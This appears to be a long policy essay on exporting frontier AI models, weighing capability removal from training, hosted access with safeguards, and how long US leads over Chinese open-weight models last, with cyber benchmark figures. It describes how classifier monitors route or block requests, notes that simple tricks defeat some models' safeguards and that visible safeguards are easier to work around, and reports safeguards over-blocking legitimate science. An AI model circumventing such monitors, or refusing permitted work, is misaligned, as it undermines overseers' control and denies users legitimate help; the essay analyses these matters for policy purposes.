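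Something similar may have happened by accident with Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by the British and American government testing centres, reports that K3 performed well below the latest leading models on cyber tasks. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, had accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that this could explain the weakness. Fable's guardrails block cybersecurity work, so its outputs would have contained few exploits for K3 to imitate. This explanation rests on an accusation, however, and K3 may instead have had less training in security than its American competitors.

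### Leaving out the practice

Developers can also leave a dangerous subject out of the training that follows pretraining, which includes reinforcement learning and mid-training on further, more carefully chosen text. To avoid giving a model practice in hacking, they remove the reinforcement-learning tasks that involve finding or exploiting security flaws but keep the ordinary programming tasks. Anthropic has trained some of its Claude Opus models without cyber tasks.

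A developer can wait until after pretraining to decide which skills to leave out, then train a home version and an export version from the same pretrained model. This makes the method cheaper than filtering the pretraining data, but it also removes less, because the pretraining data may already have included a great deal about security.

In autumn 2026, Chinese companies applied these ideas to some of their leading models. Ding and Anderson reported in Bloomberg on 17 November that Moonshot, Tencent and Alibaba had released new models with reduced offensive cyber abilities. They linked the change to an October government proposal to ban exports of AI tools for attacking critical infrastructure.

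Moonshot disclosed the most useful figures. While developing Kimi K3.1 Pro, it found that security material and vulnerability-research tasks had ended up in the model's mid-training text and reinforcement learning, according to The News' *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*. It removed them from both and kept general coding. On the company's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, K3.1 Pro scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version trained without these precautions, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. Nobody outside the company has verified the scores.

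If the figures are taken at face value, the precautions doubled the share of the test that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but it was still better at hacking than its predecessor, K3. A supporter of the bundling argument could fairly say that most of the skill survived because it came with general coding ability. A supporter of removal could answer that Moonshot filtered only the later stages of training, or filtered them imperfectly. The figures cannot settle this, but they show that withholding hacking practice from a model that codes well does not necessarily make it bad at hacking.

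Moonshot's stated aim, The Indian Express reports, is to avoid publishing weights that would advance the "absolute frontier of cyber capability". This standard is relative to other models and does not commit Moonshot to releasing only models that are weak at hacking. As the best models available elsewhere improve, it allows Moonshot to release more dangerous ones.

Tencent trained its Hy4 model for cyber defence but not attack. It trained the model to identify software flaws and help fix them but excluded material on building hacking tools, breaking into systems and testing systems for weaknesses, according to Sunil and Baptista's *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data*. When Tencent (2026) announced Hy4 on 4 November, it promised to publish the weights and accounts of its safety testing. It released the weights on 20 November, according to TechNode's *Tencent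 releases Hy4 model weights with million-token context* (2026).

Tencent's list of exclusions includes some legitimate work. Security professionals routinely test systems for weaknesses, usually because the owner has hired them to do it. Tencent had built training data for an earlier version, *Hy4 Preview*, around the work of its in-house experts, including security experts. A foreign agency that wants to check its own network may therefore find that the export model lacks a skill it needs. Tests of general coding ability would probably not reveal this drawback.

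Sunil and Baptista report that Tencent's security staff found no sign in tests that Hy4 made breaking into software easier, and that the company also found it could not meaningfully help with harmful biological experiments. These findings are somewhat reassuring, but Moonshot's comparison is better evidence of whether a skill was removed. A model can do badly on a hacking test because its developer removed the skill or because the model was never good at hacking, and only a comparison with an unfiltered version can distinguish the two.

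Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max on 16 November without publishing the weights. Bloomberg's *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals* reports that the company upgraded the model's security measures and promised smaller open-weight versions. According to TecAdmin's *Qwen4-Max Released*, Alibaba had not published a technical report or model card, so outsiders had little way to judge whether it had removed any skills from the model or only blocked their use.

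Alibaba had commercial reasons for withholding the weights of Qwen4-Max, and doing so restricts access to the model without removing its capabilities. *The open-source runway* (Jordamøn, 2026) traces the practice to September 2025, when the company first launched a major model without open weights, and connects it with Alibaba's ambitious targets for cloud revenue. Qwen4-Max is therefore not evidence that Chinese developers have found a way to separate useful skills from dangerous ones.

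Xiaojian Li, who founded the Chinese safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing offensive material strikes "a good balance between cost and effectiveness", but that no current method can eliminate a model's risk completely. A partial reduction is an improvement when a company was going to publish its weights anyway, but a government that could refuse the export should ask for more than a partial reduction.

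### Looking up what the model was never taught

Removing a subject from the training data may achieve very little if a capable model can learn it in a minute from text it is given. The user can paste in a manual or connect the model to a search tool. Hy4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro can each take in about a million tokens at once, enough for several long textbooks.

Shilov and colleagues accept much of this objection. They expect models made with their method to have the same weakness that other researchers have shown in models trained on filtered data. They recommend removal as one layer of protection among several. That suits a company that hosts its model, because the company can also watch for suspicious documents and block them, but a supplier that has handed over the weights has few other protections left.

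A better reply is that documents do not replace everything a model would have learned in training. The user has to find the right ones, which may be secret or scattered, and someone who relies on the model for expertise will struggle to recognize documents that are wrong. Reading is also a poor substitute for practice. A person who has just read a book on surgery is not a surgeon, and a long exploit involves many steps at which a beginner can fail. Shilov and colleagues mention some evidence that even fine-tuning a model on a subject may work less well than including that subject in pretraining.

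The strength of this reply depends on the recipient. A state with an established weapons programme already has the documents and the scientists to judge them, so it can supply most of what the exporter left out. A state without such a programme would find this much harder, and would also gain more from a model that included this knowledge. Removing knowledge of biological weapons would therefore hinder new programmes more than established ones.

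The reply is weaker in cybersecurity, because anyone can find detailed public writing on how to attack software. The exporter has to rely mostly on the model's lack of practice, and Moonshot's figures suggest that this may reduce the skill available to an attacker only modestly. To know what it is exporting, a supplier should test the model with a search tool and a good library, because a foreign intelligence service would certainly provide both.

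## The argument for exporting access instead of the model

Supporters of controlled access can accept most of the bundling argument, including the claim that no developer can yet cleanly remove a model's dangerous abilities. They would keep the model at home and sell foreign states only access that the supplier can monitor, restrict and revoke.

Policy writers often call this structured access. A related term, differential access, means giving a capability first or most fully to the users who will do the most good with it, usually defenders. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), applies the term to Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave selected organisations Claude Mythos Preview. IAPS fears that attackers will automate faster than defenders, because they have stronger incentives and face fewer barriers. It wants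 a similar programme for companies that make the control systems of power grids and water plants, such as Siemens and Schneider Electric, which seemed to be missing from Glasswing. Siemens is German and Schneider Electric is French, so an American programme that included them would export access.

Chicago Policy Review applies the argument to states. It says that American developers need foreign customers to help pay for the next generation of models, and that wide use of their systems spreads American standards, but that a rival could copy the most advanced models or use them to strengthen itself. It therefore proposes selling less advanced models widely and keeping the best ones hosted, so that the supplier can still withdraw them. Arms exports are a rough precedent, since the United States has sometimes kept its best equipment and sold allies a more limited version. The host of a model,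 however, can keep changing what the model does and who may use it, whereas a fighter aircraft changes little after delivery.

### How a supplier controls a hosted model

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, is a well-documented example of these controls. They begin with account vetting. Anyone can use Fable 5, but users who want fewer restrictions must apply and be approved by Anthropic. Vetting should work fairly well for public bodies, because a national cyber agency is harder to impersonate than a private researcher. But vetting only establishes who holds the account, and a supplier also needs to know who is using it and what they intend to do with the answers.

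The next control is a set of classifiers that monitor the conversation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 describes two stages for cybersecurity. First, a probe screens all traffic by reading the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while working on a request. The probe passes anything suspicious to a second language model, and the system uses both results to determine whether to block the conversation. Anthropic trained this second model on examples of forbidden exchanges, imitations of the jailbreaks that worried it most, and new attacks as its automated testers devised them. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which an AI model acts on its own, because these make large-scale abuse possible.

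Anthropic tested the classifiers on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into exploits. The classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns. A model may therefore do a fair amount of work before the purpose is clear enough to flag. Anthropic also says its cyber evaluations of Fable 5 did not include attempts to disguise the purpose, so this result does not show that the classifiers would catch someone who did.

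When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5 in Anthropic's apps, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user gets a notice. Developers who connect to Fable 5 directly get a refusal with a reason, unless they have arranged for Opus 4.8 to take over. The fallback limits the user to Opus 4.8's abilities, but these include some dangerous ones. With safeguards off, Opus 4.8 produced a full exploit in 8.8% of trials on a set of Firefox flaws, compared with 88.4% for the model behind Fable 5. A supplier that uses a fallback usually still provides some dangerous capability, and has to decide how much.

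Anthropic also requires that all traffic on models of this class be kept for 30 days, including traffic that comes through other companies' services. A classifier that checks one conversation at a time can miss an attack spread over many innocent-looking requests, and the records let Anthropic look for the pattern afterwards. The company promises not to train models on the data, to log every time an employee looks at it, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases.

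Finally, the supplier can vary these controls by user. Vetted cyber defenders get Claude Mythos 5, which is the same model with the cyber safeguards lifted. Anthropic also planned a programme for biologists that would lift the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cyber ones. A supplier can also offer a product built on a model without giving its users direct access to the model. Claude Security, which scans a customer's code and suggests patches for a person to review, runs on Mythos 5.1, the successor to Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, any business on the company's Enterprise plan can use the scanner, but only vetted users can prompt the model themselves.

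The same safeguards can protect know-how. Fable 5's classifiers also cover distillation attempts and requests for help in building leading AI models, such as designing the systems that train them. A supplier that received a request like Japan's could help with defence and send the questions about AI development to a weaker model.

### One set of weights, two products

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the best available demonstration that a supplier can sell most of a model's usefulness while withholding some of its most dangerous abilities. They have identical weights, and Anthropic calls them two configurations of one model. In early data, more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no fallback, and Anthropic says Fable 5 performed effectively the same as Mythos 5 in those sessions. Anthropic repeated the arrangement in September 2026 with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

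However, Anthropic separated requests, and the hacking ability is still in the weights. A supporter of the bundling argument can therefore accept everything about the pair and still hold that exporting the weights exports the hacking ability. Anthropic itself judged that a sophisticated state making a determined attempt could have "a significant chance" of reaching the model's unsafeguarded biological abilities, for instance by stealing the weights.

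The 95% figure is also an average over all users, most of whom never ask about exploits or viruses. Much of a foreign cyber agency's work would fall in the remaining 5%. Fable 5 initially did little to separate useful cyber capabilities from dangerous ones, since it fell back to Opus 4.8 for both defensive and offensive work. Anthropic reported that Fable 5 performed almost identically to Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks. That limits misuse, but it also means that defenders without special access gained almost nothing from the better model.

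When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, it let every user search source code for flaws but kept blocking searches for flaws in compiled binaries, the machine-readable form in which companies usually deliver software. Anthropic reasoned in its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 that the people who write and maintain a program have its source code, while attackers often have only the binary. The same rule applies to Fable 5.1.

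Allowing searches of source code but not of binaries is sensible, but the rule relies on who usually does each kind of work, and a government is an unusual user. A government may need to check a binary because the vendor of its routers will not provide the source code, and the rule would block that search. But it would let the government search the source code of any open-source program that its adversaries run.

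### What the safeguards cost honest users

Anthropic accepted from the start that Fable 5's classifiers would catch harmless requests, because it preferred broad safeguards to a later release. Narrow safeguards are hard to build, as an example from biology shows. Researchers modify a small virus, the adeno-associated virus, to carry gene therapies into cells. Anthropic found that its new models were good at predicting how a genetic change would affect the virus's outer shell, a skill that someone designing a dangerous virus could also use. Because Anthropic could not reliably tell the two uses apart, it sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8.

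The classifiers flagged scientific programming much more often than their average of under 5% of sessions. Anthropic ran its models on FrontierBench, a set of 74 hard tasks with an emphasis on subjects such as computational biology, physics simulation and formal proofs. Fable 5's classifiers flagged 42% of its calls, spread over 26% of the trials. For Opus 5, the figures were 5% and 4%. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, triggered no classifiers.

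Fable 5 scored 33.7% on these tasks, compared with 44.4% for Opus 5. Rerouting probably explains part of the gap, because Opus 4.8 alone scored only 18.7%, and Fable 5 and Opus 5 finished within a point of each other on two other software tests. The comparison also suggests that a supplier can considerably reduce the loss of performance while keeping the safeguards, since Anthropic reports that Opus 5's classifiers catch nearly as many harmful cyber requests as Fable 5's.

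*Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate the model, and that its fallback rate was 100% on ProgramBench, a test in which a model rebuilds a program from its binary and documentation. Some evaluators withheld their private test questions because of the record-keeping rule. A foreign government that wanted to test the model before relying on it would face the same difficulties, and might have more sensitive questions to withhold.

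Some of Fable 5's safeguards were at first invisible to users. Anthropic, quoted by thezvi in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, explained that it could target invisible safeguards more narrowly and so catch fewer harmless requests. It apologised for "the wrong tradeoff" and made them visible, warning that false alarms would increase for a while because users can more easily work around a safeguard they can see. For an ally, visibility is worth some false alarms, because an agency that unknowingly receives a weaker answer may conclude that its code is safe when a better model would have found the flaw.

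A fair reply to the complaints is that the public was never going to get Mythos. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* says that the alternative to being sent back to Opus 5% of the time was using Opus all the time. That is right for ordinary customers, who lost nothing they had before. It is less persuasive for an allied government choosing between hosted access and its own model, because that government has to count every blocked request as a disadvantage of hosting.

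### Access for allied agencies

OpenAI runs a comparable programme called Daybreak, which gives selected defenders access to its cybersecurity models. Its foreign users include NATO's Communications and Information Agency, the European Union's cyber agency ENISA, the national cyber agencies of France, Germany and Poland, and Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation, which uses it to protect civilian infrastructure. According to OpenAI, NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens a month for this work, counting both input and output.

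ENISA used the models to find four flaws in software that EU institutions run, and developers have published fixes for all four. ENISA and CERT-EU, which handles security incidents for EU institutions, also reviewed 27 software projects with leading models from OpenAI and others, and reported on the work in November 2026. Maintainers assessed 88 of the suspected flaws and confirmed 95% of them. That rate is impressive because maintainers waste a lot of time on false reports, but it covers only the suspected flaws they assessed.

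The Polish team, CERT Polska, found six flaws in RouterOS, the operating system of MikroTik's routers. The team's researchers directed the work and tested the findings on real machines. MikroTik issued fixes, and CERT Polska confirmed that the fixes stopped attacks it had already observed.

These results come from OpenAI, which has a product to sell, but others can easily check published fixes. The results are good evidence that a foreign agency can get real defensive value from a model whose weights it never holds. They don't show that the supplier could have prevented misuse, because OpenAI mentions no refused requests or closed accounts. All of Daybreak's recipients are allies or partners whom the United States wants better defended, so the arrangement is still untested with a state that Washington distrusts.

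### Knowledge that leaves with the user

A classifier cannot control what users do with the answers it lets through. The Polish researchers knew of six flaws in MikroTik's routers, which other countries also use, before the company fixed them. They told the company, but another agency might have kept the flaws secret and passed them to its country's hackers, and nothing in the model's settings would have stopped it. IAPS describes a Chinese system that channels newly found flaws to the state, which either reports them to the developers or keeps them for attacks.

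The supplier can still refuse to turn a flaw into an exploit, but refusing protects less now that exploits can be written faster. IAPS cites figures that put the average time between the disclosure of a flaw and a working exploit at 2.3 years in 2018 and 20 hours in April 2026. In a test by Anthropic, Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit for a publicly known Windows flaw, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). A state with capable hackers, or with a second model that has fewer restrictions, could get an explanation of the flaw from one supplier and use those hackers or that model to write the exploit.

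Allied access sometimes extends beyond defence. OpenAI supported Crossed Swords, a 2026 exercise run by a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre. Participants built and deployed AI agents for "cyber operations" and worked alongside them. Military planners commonly use that phrase for both attack and defence. The supplier's government may want its allies to have those skills, so this is not necessarily a failure of control.

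Hosting the model gives the supplier a record of the software flaws that a foreign agency finds with it, which the supplier would not have if it handed over the weights. A secret flaw is valuable to an attacker only until someone fixes it, so an agency that keeps one for an attack has to worry that the supplier will notice and warn the software's developer. This should discourage agencies from hoarding flaws, but only if someone reads the records before they are deleted, and a supplier that promised its customers privacy may be reluctant to look.

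Access control can withhold exploits, long automated attacks and help with building new models, but a user who is allowed to search for flaws will learn about them. A supplier has to decide whether it minds the recipient having that knowledge, and it usually will if the recipient is a rival's security agency.

### A switch in another country

In June 2026 the US barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order lasted only 18 days, but it showed foreign customers that Washington could interrupt a commercial service they were already using. The recipient therefore depends on both the company that runs the model and the government that can give that company orders.

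Record-keeping is another worry for the recipient. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*, a consultancy's advice to businesses, warns that governments might be able to see records retained for safety monitoring.

An essay in Chicago Policy Review favours hosted access but warns that allies who depend on it may build their own systems or turn to China if American restrictions are too broad or unpredictable. The United States would then lose the influence it hoped to keep. The essay doubts that Europe can match the leading American models soon, because it lacks cheap energy, a single capital market and cloud companies of American size. It also expects dependence on China to be deeper and harder to contest than dependence on the United States, which is plausible for hosted Chinese services but less so for open-weight models, since nobody can withdraw them.

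The proposed remedy is an agreement on allied access that would set out what determines the level of capability an ally receives, when Washington may restrict it, and how the ally is protected against sudden withdrawal. In return, allies would accept common security standards, report incidents, control who uses the model and limit its transfer to others. Washington would revoke access only in emergencies, not as a routine means of pressure.

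Every promise not to cut off access weakens the control that made hosting attractive. If a supplier promises 90 days' notice, a recipient that has begun to misuse the model can keep using it for another 90 days. The parties could agree that misuse ends the notice period, but they would then need a way of establishing misuse that both trust, and most of the evidence would be in the supplier's records.

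The dependence matters more for some uses than for others. An agency that scans its software once a year and then loses access still has the patches, and it can look for another model before the next scan. A network that relies on a hosted model every hour to investigate suspicious activity would lose part of its defence at once, perhaps during the crisis that led the supplier's government to intervene. At up to 300 billion tokens a month, NATO may already be closer to the second case than to the first.

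## The argument that withholding gains little against a rival

Some sceptics think the dispute over separating capabilities matters less than either side supposes. They argue that a capable rival will have much the same abilities within months, because its own companies will build them or its agencies will download an open-weight model. If the supplier withholds them, an ally that depends on it loses them at once, as do the people who defend the ally's networks.

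A supplier that withholds a model from a rival gains only the difference between what the rival could do with it and what the rival can do anyway. Suppose that American developers learn to make a model that can repair software but cannot attack it. If Chinese developers will have a model that does both by the autumn, exporting only the safe version in spring delays China's ability to attack software by a few months. Exporting nothing delays it by about as long and also leaves America's allies without the repairs.

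How much this proves depends on how long the delay is and what anyone can do with it.

### How long a lead lasts

Researchers usually measure a lead by finding the oldest leading model that a follower's new model can match and counting the months between the two releases. The result depends a good deal on what they test.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one index of general ability. In May 2026 it compared the best open-weight models since January with the best closed models, whose developers don't release the weights. The closed models led by an average of 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI took more than eight months to make that improvement, twice the average lag Epoch AI reports, so a lag in months only roughly indicates the gap in ability.

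CAISI, the US government's testing centre, borrows its method from exam marking. It treats models as pupils and benchmark tasks as exam questions, then estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task. The chance that a model solves a task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

which is one half when ability equals difficulty and approaches 1 as ability pulls ahead. CAISI (2026) used this method on DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, with tests of cyber skills, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. On CAISI's scale, 200 extra points roughly triple the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, which gives GPT-5.5 about 13 times the odds. If V4 Pro solves a certain kind of task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

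CAISI found that DeepSeek's V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was released in August 2025. In DeepSeek's own results, the model matched American ones that were only two months old. CAISI's estimate is more credible because CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results and included some that are not public. A comparison in *How far behind are open models* also suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

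For export controls, the lag in cyber skills may matter more than the lag in general ability. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute tested open-weight models on 70 short tasks and some long attacks on simulated networks. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) on the short tasks but only Opus 4.5 (November 2025) on the long attacks. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) also puts the model's cyber skills level with Opus 4.6, but its overall ability level with GPT-5.2 (December 2025).

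Z.ai released a stronger model, GLM-5.3, in August. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* gives CAISI's estimate of its lag, and Barry's *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* gives Epoch AI's longer estimate.

| Measured by | Follower | Abilities tested | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight models since January | General | 4 months on average |
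| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | About 4 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, September 2026, in The Straits Times | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026, in Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

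The sceptics are therefore right that a lead lasts months rather than years. It is less clear that leads are getting shorter. UK AISI measured a cyber lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, and the gap on its tests has since narrowed. But the summaries in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* give a general lag of about three months in October 2025 and a slightly longer average for early 2026.

All these figures are based on when anyone could download a comparable model. China's government might get one earlier if a laboratory shared it before publication. But American developers keep some models to themselves for a while, which would lengthen the real lead.

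A harder problem for the sceptics is that followers may be catching up quickly partly because leaders sell access to their models. The US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concludes that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. If that is true, the lags in the table come from a period when Chinese developers could copy capabilities from American models by using them. A supplier that stopped this copying might keep its lead longer, though nobody has measured how much longer.

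### Kimi K3 and what came after it

A lag in months gives little information about what the follower cannot yet do. The joint UK AISI and CAISI assessment of Kimi K3, published a week after the model's release, is more specific.

One of its two tests was ExploitBench, which uses 41 Chrome flaws. A model earns credit for each stage it reaches, starting with simple steps such as reproducing a crash. The last and most serious stage is arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can run any command. K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, the previous best open-weight model. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder. K3 earned its score without achieving arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 tasks, whereas the best closed models achieved it on an average of 20.

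The other test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17 and GLM-5.2 reached step 11, while the most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven for the two strongest closed models.

UK AISI and CAISI call these results preliminary. Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited which tests they could run, so K3's overall cyber rating is based on ExploitBench alone and has a wide margin of error. They tested the American models with system-level safeguards off, so the scores overstate the gap between K3 and what an ordinary foreign customer could get from an American company. K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The simulated network was easier to attack than a real one, with no active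 defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a route its designers had deliberately left open.

Small differences between scores also deserve some caution. In its own assessment earlier that month, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on ExploitBench instead of 24%. The gap between K3 and the American leaders is far too large for such variation to explain.

K3 scored 0 out of 41, but GLM-5.3 arrived a month later, and Anthropic's researchers tested it. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that it can build complete exploits by itself, as Mythos Preview could in April. According to Anthropic figures published in The Straits Times, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12% of attempts and Mythos in 14%. Anthropic also says that simple tricks usually defeat GLM-5.3's safeguards. Because Anthropic competes with Z.ai, this claim needs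 some independent support. Tests by the security company Irregular offer some, as GLM-5.3 refused none of the offensive tasks.

By then the leading developers had better models. GLM-5.3 completed three of Irregular's 13 attack scenarios at least once, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical test. A follower that has matched the best model from April can therefore still be well behind the best model in September.

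Attackers do not always need September's best model. Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* cites researchers at the security company CrowdStrike who said hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. On some tasks the gap may have closed. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* describes a November 2026 comparison by an Israeli company, A Security, which planted flaws in web applications and had seven models look for them. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws per run and GLM-5.3 found 86%, matching or beating the other five models, which came from Google, xAI and OpenAI. But the test included no Anthropic model, and finding planted flaws is much easier than taking over a browser.

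### National power and wide use

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding offers a different reason to doubt that separating capabilities settles much. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he studies general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, which many industries can use. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A general-purpose technology raises productivity across an economy only after many firms have adopted it and reorganised their work around it.
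2. This takes a long time and requires large numbers of competent engineers, not just a few brilliant ones.
3. The country that spreads the technology most widely therefore gains the most, even if another country invented it or dominates the industry that makes it.
4. Economic strength of this kind eventually supports military power.

One of his cases is the rise of the United States in the late nineteenth century. Germany was ahead in industries such as chemicals, but the United States spread machine-based manufacturing through more of its economy, helped by a broad supply of ordinary mechanical engineers.

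If Jeffrey Ding is right, a supplier could remove every dangerous skill from a model and still strengthen a rival by exporting it. A model that can't help with exploits or viruses can still help factories, hospitals and tax offices do more work with the same people, and the rival's government can spend some of the extra income on its armed forces. This supports wider controls than the bundling argument does. A supplier worried about a rival's overall power would have to restrict ordinary civil use too, and would care more about how much AI the rival can run than about which skills that AI has.

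The same reasoning can count against controls. If adoption matters most, a rival may lose little by using a model that is a few months old. Suppose the newest model raises output by 10% in the parts of an economy that use it, and an older one by 9%. A supplier country that uses the newest model in 20% of its economy gains 2%, while a rival that uses the older one in 40% gains 3.6%. The newest model would raise the rival's gain to 4%, so withholding it lowers that gain by only 0.4% of output. The supplier could gain far more by getting its own firms to use the models they already have. These numbers are invented, but the result holds whenever models differ less than rates of adoption do.

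How much withholding a model achieves therefore depends mostly on what else the recipient could use. If a state had no comparable model and no way to download one, all of its gain would come from the transfer. China has its own models, so an American transfer would add only the difference in quality, unless American companies also supplied the computing power and engineers needed to put the models into wide use.

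The argument is also limited to gains that build up slowly across an economy. A handful of people with a working exploit can do damage without any change in how their country's firms work. Supporters of controls on dangerous skills can therefore fully accept Jeffrey Ding's account of national power and still want to keep those skills from small groups.

### What withholding costs allies and suppliers

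Critics of withholding say that it makes allies dependent and therefore less secure. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) write in *Sovereign by necessity?* that after Washington's order of June 2026, businesses and government users in allied countries lost access to Anthropic's best models without warning or contractual remedy. They argue that such access is becoming part of national cyber defence.

Few allies can replace a leading model themselves. Woodward and Rogoyski note that two countries control about 90% of the computing power for such models, and that the cost of keeping up grows by a factor of two to three and a half each year. They concede that the danger lies mostly in the future, because attackers still succeed mainly through basic failings, such as unpatched systems and default passwords, which an ally can fix without a leading model.

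Allies that depend on another state's models have a reason to prefer open-weight ones, which are cheap and which nobody can withdraw. At list prices, one long run on UK AISI's simulated network cost roughly $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, though V4 Pro did not get as far.

The best open-weight models are mostly Chinese. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) expects restrictions without a supervised alternative to push users towards providers outside Western regulation or tools that nobody monitors. The American supplier would then lose the customer and the records it might have used to detect misuse.

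A supplier could lose considerable business by withholding its models. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that brought Anthropic's annualised revenue to more than $65 billion. Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, warns that the American bet on leading models may be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative. Sales also fund a supplier's next models, so giving up enough sales may shorten its lead.

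The House Homeland Security Committee compares the spread of Chinese models to the spread of telecoms equipment made by the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Another House committee warned in 2012 that this equipment threatened American networks, but small and rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and it worked. Congress later had to pay to remove it. The Homeland Security Committee thinks China is now publishing model weights as a strategy to make other countries dependent, and has begun to turn that dependence into revenue.

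But the committee's evidence also weakens the claim that export restrictions are to blame. The committee finds that Chinese open-weight models are widely used across the American economy, where companies can normally buy American models without a licence. It attributes their popularity to price, customisation and performance close to that of the best models. Foreign customers presumably care about the same things, and many of them would therefore choose Chinese models even without American restrictions. Restrictions probably matter most to governments and to companies that run essential services, which can pay for the best model but would be seriously harmed if they suddenly lost access to it.

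Safeguards can have the same effect as an export ban. When leading models refused to help Hugging Face during the July break-in, the company turned to GLM-5.2, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can help stop millions more. A critic in the same article thinks he overstates the benefit, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics within a week, faster than a hospital can.

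China may soon make its best models harder to get as well. Ding and Anderson report that its commerce ministry's draft rules of October 2026 could restrict the overseas deployment of models that the government considers "world-leading". This would weaken the sceptics' case, but only for some states. China's own agencies would still have the models, so an American refusal would affect them no more than before. States with no leading developers of their own could no longer count on downloading a substitute, so withholding American models from them would have a greater effect on security but also greater drawbacks.

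### What a few months can buy

A four-month lead can still be valuable if defenders use it. UK AISI describes the lag as time for people with access to the best closed models to strengthen their systems before others get similar abilities without the safeguards. Fasano and colleagues report that participants in Project Glasswing used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities before GLM-5.3 arrived.

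Finding a flaw protects users only once they receive the fix, and publishing the fix can help attackers before then. Open-source projects such as Firefox often publish a fix in their code before they ship it in an update. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working one-click exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Defenders with a four-month lead therefore need to find the flaws, write the fixes and deliver them within that time. Attackers could use the follower's model to exploit any flaw whose fix has been published but not yet delivered.

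This is a good reason to delay a rival, but it is also a reason to include allies from the start. If American defenders get a model in January and a comparable open-weight model appears in May, they have four months to prepare. An ally that has to wait for the open-weight model can't start preparing until May, when attackers get it too. The sceptics' complaint about allies therefore still holds even if withholding works against the rival.

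Supporters of withholding can also reply that a lead in how much AI a country can run may last longer than a lead in the quality of its models. Gomes cites Epoch AI data from 2025 showing that the United States had about three quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance, a measure of the computing power available for AI, and China had about 15%. If both countries had the same model and similar chips, and devoted the same share of their computing power to running it, the United States could run about five copies for every Chinese one. More copies could search more software for flaws and serve more firms, and serving more firms matters if Jeffrey Ding is right about the importance of wide use.

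The five-to-one ratio probably overstates the practical advantage, because a country whose models need less computing power per task can run more of them on the same chips. Scale also matters less for a single attack than for a whole economy, since even a poor state could afford a browser exploit at $1,000.

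## How closely dangerous skill follows general ability

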